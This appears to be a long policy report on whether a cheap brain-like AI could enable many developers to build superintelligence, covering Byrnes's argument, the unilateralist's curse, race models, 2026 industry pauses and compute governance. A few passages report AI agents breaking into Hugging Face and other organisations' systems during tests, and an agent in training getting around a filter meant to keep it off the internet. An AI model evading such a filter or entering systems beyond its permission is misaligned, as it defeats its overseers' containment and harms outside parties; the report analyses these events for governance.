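Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the winning project could be cheap. Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the brain at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how people could make brain-like AI safe. He expects such an AI to replace language models as the leading approach, probably in 5 to 25 years, and hopes that researchers will take a long time to discover it. He makes five main claims:

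1. The human cortex proves that a much better learning method exists. He argues for this.
2. Language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He says he won't argue for this here.
3. The better method will need very little computing. About one gaming graphics card could train a system of human ability from scratch, and run it at human speed. He calls this a guess, says he won't defend it here and refers readers to an earlier post.
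4. Once the method does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He argues for this at length.
5. Tens of thousands of people and organisations will then be able to train a superintelligence. He infers this from the low cost, and therefore expects rules for large data centres to achieve little.

#### The cortex

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state and learns everything from vision to reasoning. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and relatively little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation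 based on them has any practical use today.

This is good evidence that there is a powerful way of learning that people have not yet discovered. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, and weaker still that it would need little computing on computer chips, since even a short program can take a century to run.

#### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. His only support is that different methods can improve at different rates as compute grows, as LSTMs and Transformers do. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $45,000 at the $2 an hour and 25% utilisation used throughout this report.

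In a footnote, he says he really expects researchers to use about ten H100s, and elsewhere he says training would take a couple of weeks. Running ten H100s for two weeks would provide about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost $6,700. The two figures differ by a factor of almost seven, so he evidently means them as rough estimates. A single researcher could raise either sum.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of the best gaming card of 2025. Byrnes's guess can be right only if the algorithm needs only a tiny fraction of those connections or stores them far more compactly.

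#### Thirty person-years

Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years, which is well within reach of a small team. But Byrnes starts counting only when the method first does something impressive, such as helping with AI research. He thinks reaching this point takes most of the work, and researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain.

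Byrnes expects the rest to go quickly because a brain-like AI would not learn mainly by imitation. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that a system able to reach human understanding this way could go beyond it with more training and little extra research. Engineers could also make it larger and faster than a brain, or run many copies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, assumes that crossing the same gap with language models takes millions of person-years.

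If Byrnes is right, a team that invented the method would need to do little more work to build the best system. But a small team would have to finish before a rich laboratory heard about the method and ran it on thousands of times as many chips.

### Objections and replies

Byrnes considers the objection that a method needing far less computing would be worth a fortune, so somebody should have found it already. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to progress fairly smoothly. Byrnes concedes that sudden, long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he offers counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. The suitcase is a poor comparison, because few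 people were looking for a better one, whereas companies spend billions looking for better AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison, since talented people have worked on it for more than a century.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a stronger version of the objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. He expects a crude form of any new method to come first, probably on a huge cluster and perhaps in combination with a language model. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

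Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates from data on an earlier version of the program that going from the level of a skilled human player to far beyond the best humans takes 30 to 300 times more computing. That would raise the cost of Byrnes's $6,700 run to between $200,000 and $2 million. A start-up could still afford this, so the objection weakens Byrnes's claim about speed more than his claim about cost.

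Byrnes replied that crude versions would do only what language models can already do, so hardly anyone would care about them. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's, which were fairly strong but had little to do with what replaced them. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the analogy holds, language models will already be doing much of people's work when the new method arrives. The new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using far more computing than a few people working on their own would have.

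Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any richer group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years for the same transition, so the 3% estimate covers only part of it.

#### Rival architectures

Several newer designs, including Mamba, xLSTM and RWKV, perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better. Another commenter infers that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains now come from scale. He also quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks AI researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets.

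A third reader suggested that the designs might have the same limit because they share the same general approach. Researchers train all of them to predict human text, so their similar scores are weak evidence about a system that learns in some other way. Byrnes gives a similar answer to people who expect the next method to be just another kind of machine learning. He thinks learning algorithms can differ enormously in how much they achieve with a given amount of compute.

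#### What evolution implies

The brain evolved in small steps, each of which generally had to help the animal that inherited it. One commenter therefore expects the brain's algorithm to consist of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty, each useful by itself and hard to discover. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI with the ability of an unskilled worker, or one that was extremely expensive to run. Progress would then be gradual, and rivals would have time to notice.

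Byrnes accepts that the brain has many essential parts. He replies that a system missing some of them would do nothing beyond what language models can do, so it would not look impressive until researchers had almost finished. Another reader compared the task to copying a steam engine piece by piece, which may produce nothing useful until the last piece is added.

Neither side knows how many insights are missing or how much each would achieve alone. Hanson asked a similar question in 2008. The argument from evolution makes a sudden jump seem less likely, but a single late improvement could still account for most of the gain.

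Language models could also find the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to be only helpful tools in the search, much like earlier software. If he is wrong, the richest laboratories would have the best chance of making the discovery, because they can run the most AI agents.

### The computing in a human lifetime

A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. The commenter puts the price of that much computing at about $200,000 in mid-2025 and about $30,000 five years later.

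The calculation multiplies the brain's operations per second by its age in seconds. A 30-year-old has lived about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the estimate implies roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nobody can measure the brain's speed directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain.

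| Assumed speed of the brain, FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Cost at $2 an hour and 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | About 10²² | $21,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | About 3 × 10²³ | $670,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | About 10²⁶ | $210 million |

The comment's $200,000 figure therefore depends on cheaper chips or higher utilisation than this report assumes. The best gaming cards of 2025 perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the precision usual for training, so Byrnes's idea that one card could match a brain is consistent with the low end of Carlsmith's range. His short training run is harder to justify. Two weeks on ten H100s supply only a hundredth of the lifetime estimate, so avoiding the human inefficiencies he lists would have to save a factor of a hundred.

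A developer with enough computing still needs the right algorithm. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the lifetime estimate, but the model was far less capable than an adult. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky criticised people who planned to work out how many operations the brain performs, buy a computer of that speed and run the best available neural network on it. He thought such plans let people believe they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works.

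The computing a human brain does in a lifetime covers one run of a learning algorithm that already exists. Evolution took far longer to produce that algorithm, and Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans appeared. Researchers can skip much of that search because they can reason about what they are doing and examine actual brains, but nobody knows how much.

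Cheaper computing lets small teams make more attempts. At $30,000 per run, $10 million would pay for more than 300 training runs at the scale of a human lifetime, which no small team could have afforded a decade ago. The same commenter still thinks that cheaper computing and greater investment in research do not, on their own, justify putting the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

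### Who is paying for alternatives

Byrnes expects progress towards the new method to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results freely. Jolicoeur-Martineau's puzzle solver, which cost about $580 to train, shows that a small model can still beat large ones at a narrow task. John Carmack, a programmer known for the video game *Doom*, has pursued general AI on a modest budget. He raised $20 million for his company, Keen Technologies, in 2022, and its small staff have worked on programs that learn to play Atari games.

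But some of the best-known people looking beyond language models have raised far more:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It is developing world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next.
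- David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, raised about $1 billion in 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human text, which is close to the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.
- Flapping Airplanes, the neolab that wants to train AI with less data and computing, started with $180 million in January 2026.

This funding doesn't prove that a new method needs a billion dollars, because investors compete to back famous founders, and much of the money may go on salaries or on computing for later products. But it is evidence against Byrnes's expectation that a new approach will struggle to attract attention until it can do things language models can't. It also makes a discovery by a small team with little money less likely, since a well-funded laboratory that found a promising method could try it on thousands of chips almost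 at once.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system that learned without imitating human text, trained on a few chips and did something valuable that no language model could. An earlier sign might be a method that improves much faster with compute than the Transformer does. Testing such a method at small scale could cost very little, as comparing Transformers with LSTMs did, but a small test would not prove that the advantage holds at larger scale.

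Byrnes also thinks language models will never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If one did, his case for needing a new method would be much weaker. His case would be stronger if models kept failing at long independent projects despite far more training.

Greenblatt's view would gain support if new methods arrived as additions to language models, worked first on the largest clusters, and took years to become cheap. It would also gain support if the laboratories pursuing alternatives needed more computing each time their results improved.

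The lack of an impressive brain-like AI today is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the method to go from seeming unimportant to producing superintelligence in at most two years. He does not rule out that this could happen within a week, in a single training run.

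## What one developer can do alone: going ahead and stopping

The cost of a capability determines how many people or organisations could build it alone. If Byrnes is right about a cheap successor to language models, tens of thousands of people or organisations could build a superintelligence. If the best system always costs tens of billions of dollars, only about five companies could. The work goes ahead if even one of these developers is willing, but a halt lasts only if all of them keep to it.

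### When the most optimistic actor decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England, saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, the person who is most optimistic about it decides whether it happens.

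They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it doesn't require anyone to be selfish. In their model every actor wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Each one estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With n actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

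1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, each actor's chance of getting it wrong, is only 1%, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five actors, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with ten thousand. In the paper's example, the harm is as large as the typical error, so each actor has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and four actors bring the risk to about half.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times n. If lower costs let ten times as many developers build something, p has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

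#### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that actors make mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they often agree, rightly or wrongly. If a hundred developers formed ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group always reached the same verdict, the 63% would fall to about 10%.

Other simplifications make the formula too reassuring. People who consider a technology dangerous may never learn to build it, so those who can build it are probably more optimistic than experts in general. Bostrom and colleagues raise this when they discuss who should have a vote. The model also leaves out developers' desire for money and prestige. And it gives an action the same value whoever takes it, although a careful developer's AI may be safer than a careless developer's.

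#### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The simplest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may still disagree afterwards, however, and sharing the evidence is sometimes dangerous in itself.

Actors can also correct for the curse on their own. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Likewise, a developer about to go ahead can ask what it would believe if it knew everyone else had decided not to. In one worked example, the values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

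The last remedy is to leave the decision to the group by obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

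Developers can vote only if they can find one another, which is far easier for five large companies than for ten thousand unknown teams. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that unilateral action has mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that the curse only offset this deference. Even if unilateral action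 has a good record, that is little reassurance about an action whose worst outcome nobody could undo.

### How many developers could act

The number of developers able to do something alone depends on what they are trying to do, and nobody has counted them directly. The closest thing to a count is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects how many notable models (the best, most cited or most widely used ones) developers will train with a given amount of compute. It starts from the likely size of the largest training run and assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below that level roughly as it has been since 2010.

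In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 11 models in 2030 will each use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. The low and high scenarios give 3 and 56. One company may release several of these models, and in the low scenario one or two developers produce all three. At that ratio, 11 models would come from about four to seven developers, which is close to the number of companies competing for first place in 2026.

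More developers could follow within a year. By the formula from Ho and colleagues used earlier, a developer with equally good methods needs about one twenty-sixth of the leader's training compute to be a year behind the frontier. Z.ai and MiniMax have remained competitive while spending $141 million to $216 million a year on research computing, and the average neolab has raised several times that. Twenty to fifty developers seems a reasonable guess, allowing for the other Chinese developers and the richer neolabs.

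Each year, more developers can afford a given amount of compute. Epoch AI counts models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount that would cost about $225 million at the rental price and utilisation used earlier. The first it knew of was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. In May 2025, it projected 10 such models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528 across its scenarios). These projections exclude anything that developers keep secret.

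Many more organisations could reproduce an older capability. By May 2025, at least 324 known models had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, or about $225,000 of computing. Many other organisations could have afforded this but had no reason to try. If an open-weight model already has the capability, a user only has to download the model.

| Aim | Rough cost | Developers who could do it | Chance that at least one acts, at 1% each |
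|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the field | More than $10 billion a year | About 5 | 5% |
| Follow within a year | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | 20 to 50 | 18% to 39% |
| Reproduce a four-year-old capability that cost $100 million | $77,000 to $1.2 million for one successful run | Thousands | Almost certain |

The last column exaggerates the difference in one respect, because by the time thousands of teams can build something, everybody else has had years to prepare. But 1% may be far too low for a group of thousands that includes criminals.

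There is no time to prepare if a dangerous capability is cheap to build from the start. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worries that very many people could become able to build an unsafe general AI before anyone has built a safe one. She thinks this is most plausible if safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI and individuals get a lot more computing power. In her view, large organisations could not slow the spread much, because they are bad at keeping software secret and secrecy makes recruiting harder. She also considers a case in which somebody builds a safe AI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

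### How rivals affect the risks a developer takes

The unilateralist's curse concerns whether anyone goes ahead. The number of competitors also affects how carefully developers proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) gives a simple model of this effect.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

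Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

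When teams know their own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The winner therefore takes more risks when its lead is narrow.

These are the chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
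|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here, especially between two teams. Reducing enmity (e) helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing, halving it lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Extra teams don't always increase the risk. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, a larger field can lower the risk by making a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

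The percentages apply to a hypothetical race that one team wins outright and in which precautions always slow a team down. Real developers release one AI model after another, and some safety work improves the product. In the race model, n counts only the teams that could finish first, so it doesn't include the thousands that can reproduce old capabilities, though a cheap new architecture would increase it.

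### Stopping alone in 2026

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because one party can block a plan that needs everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. If a halt to AI development required all able developers to take part, and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all agreed would be 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty. A developer worried about AI may therefore consider stopping by itself.

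Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous models, once committed the company to pause alone if its safeguards were not good enough. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead." In June Anthropic published a report, *When AI builds itself*, which favoured having the option to slow frontier development. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company offered to pause only if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same. According to a Fudan University summary of the report, Anthropic expected a pause by one laboratory to accomplish much less.

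Within months, two leading developers had paused some of their work anyway. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

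Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models entered other organisations' systems, as The Indian Express (2026) reports. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

#### The argument over pacing

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and then seeking cooperation between countries. Trent (2026) says in a hostile account, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Employees of frontier laboratories also wrote an open letter on the subject.

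Mark Zuckerberg disagreed and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. On his view, each company can decide for itself when to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected, but argued that companies should not set the pace at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

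Anthropic was more cautious in its October prospectus than in the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. Yet Anthropic also disclosed there that it had already delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to make its parameters harder to steal.

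Amodei gave more detail in a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic would start pretraining in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if security and alignment (making the model pursue the aims its developers intend) were not good enough by then. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

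These steps go further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggested. They don't contradict Kaplan's argument, which was about promising in advance to stop for as long as necessary.

| Developer | What it held back in 2026 | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
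| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusts its added safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

### What a lone pause achieves

The case against pausing alone is that rivals would carry on, so less careful companies would build the same systems anyway. Anthropic has often made this argument. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses the campaigner Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which includes its remark that "you can't do safety from second place."

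A leading developer that pauses alone delays the frontier by at most the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. A developer in second place doesn't delay the frontier at all by pausing. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, the next advance comes six weeks later and the leader still makes it. If the leader is only one month ahead, the same pause lets a rival make the advance first, one month later than the leader would have.

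In the second essay, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So one American company can delay for a few months at best before rivals catch up, while all of them together might delay for up to a year.

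A few months can still be useful, for example to fix a known security weakness. Followers that learn from the leader's models may also have to wait longer. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to both sides, because the strongest team can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A developer that wants to be careful does need a lead, but the lead improves safety only if the developer is willing to give up some of it.

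Anthropic has held back a release at least once. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. A company that holds back a release loses customers and revenue, but it can still use the model in its own research, so this slows the frontier less than delaying training does.

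The effect of one developer pausing also depends on how many others could do the same work. In the earlier example, each developer has a 1% chance of doing something harmful. If one of five drops out, the total risk falls by about a fifth, from 4.9% to 3.9%. If one of a hundred drops out, it falls from 63.4% to 63.0%. Restraint by one company can therefore make a difference at the frontier, where capital costs keep the field small, but it does almost nothing about a capability that thousands of teams can reproduce.

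#### What it costs to stop

The capital costs that keep the field small also make stopping expensive. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year from September 2026, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Most of that money wouldn't be wasted during a pause in pretraining, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or study safety. But customers want new models, and Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic can afford a six-week delay, but a year's delay would leave it selling models of an age that few of its customers now choose.

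Shareholders can't easily overrule such a decision at Anthropic, because its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes. The founders still depend on investors and lenders to pay for the next model.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how much a long one would harm a developer. OpenAI's summer pause did it little visible harm. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. But Anthropic had also suspended some of its work that summer, so comparing the two doesn't show how a company that pauses fares against one that doesn't.

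#### Setting an example

One company's pause could achieve more if other companies copied it. Amodei wrote that he was describing Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others." There is some precedent, since Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. Critics of the November essay pointed out that Google, for one, was not slowing down.

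An example also has to be believable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore reasonable evidence of a delay, but a rival can learn much less from it about how much work the delay held up, or whether Anthropic would wait any longer if the rival stopped too.

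## Whether the need for computing lets governments limit development

When a developer pauses voluntarily, its rivals have to rely on its own account of how much work it held back. If frontier training depends on something officials can find, count and withhold, a government could check this for itself. Chips in large data centres may meet those conditions, so several laws and treaty proposals set limits by the number of operations used in training.

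### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

The fullest case for this approach comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- Large clusters are easy to detect. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, in buildings as big as several football fields with heavy power and cooling equipment. About 140 data centres of the size used for GPT-4 existed in 2023.
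- Owners can deny access. Two people can't use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. Nobody can recall a published algorithm in this way, and the American government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.
- Officials can measure it. If they know how many chips a cluster has and how fast each one is, they can work out the largest training run it could complete in a month. There is no such measure of a researcher's talent.
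- Few companies supply it. Besides the near-monopolies of TSMC and ASML, Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres.

Even after officials find a data centre, they need reports from its owner or some way to monitor the work to learn what its chips are doing. Either could expose trade secrets or customers' private data, so Sastry and colleagues want controls to cover only industrial-scale AI computing and exclude consumers' devices.

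### How chips differ from uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades through export controls, inspections and careful accounts of where material goes. In both cases a dangerous product depends on a physical input that is hard to make. The details differ in ways that matter for enforcement:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
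| Detection | Radioactivity helps inspectors find and identify it | Chips give off no such signal, but large data centres are conspicuous |
| Purpose | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons usually need about 90% | The same chips can train a dangerous model or one that forecasts the weather |
| Use | A reactor or a bomb consumes it | A chip can do one job after another for years |
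| Suppliers | Between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled equipment | A single company at some steps |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a model's parameters can copy it almost for free |

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and seal the container, but they have to keep checking what a chip or a centrifuge is used for. Theft and publication are a bigger problem (last row of the table). A government that steals a bomb design still needs the material, as the Soviet Union did, whereas a stolen or published model is already the finished product.

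The system for controlling nuclear weapons has worked fairly well. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon, and few countries have built one. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built theirs either outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after it opened for signature. A similar record for AI would not be good enough for people who believe a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

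### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That much computing costs about $22 million at the price and utilisation used throughout this report. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

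The Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same class as those above it, and a developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold belongs there, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The legal text on ai-act-law.eu also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

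California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the National Law Review reports. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has billions of dollars but sells nothing, could train a model above the threshold and face only the lighter duties.

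SB 53 replaced a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the new act as a shift away from telling developers how to operate and towards making them disclose what they do. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A state agency now reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

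None of these laws caps the size of a training run. A developer that can pay for 10²⁷ FLOP may use it, provided it meets the legal duties that come with a run of that size. The Commission can, as a last resort, order a dangerous model off the European market, but that power applies to sales rather than training. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it also set no maximum. President Trump has since revoked it.

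### What chip export controls have done

Export controls limit what some developers can build by denying them hardware. The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. On 16 November 2026, it extended them to data centres in other countries that Chinese companies might use. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump has also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

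American developers have much more compute than Chinese developers, but it is hard to say how much of that gap the controls caused, because the Chinese companies also had far less money. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged by a roughly constant amount even as the gap in training compute widened.

The controls have probably kept Chinese developers from leading, but not from following several months behind. They may also weaken the case for governing compute in the long run. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country cut off from foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave current suppliers with less control.

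### Proposals for a hard limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps on computing in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he has since revised. The first would ban any AI that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, which was more than any model had used when he wrote. The second would limit how fast an AI can run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, to keep it from operating far faster than people can follow.

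Because few companies make the chips, Aguirre thinks governments could enforce his limits with the cooperation of a handful of large firms. Chipmakers could build in locks that they control remotely, as Apple can lock a stolen phone. He admits that compute is an imprecise measure of danger and that his ceiling probably wouldn't prevent a disruptive general AI. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are at once very capable, very general and able to act independently.

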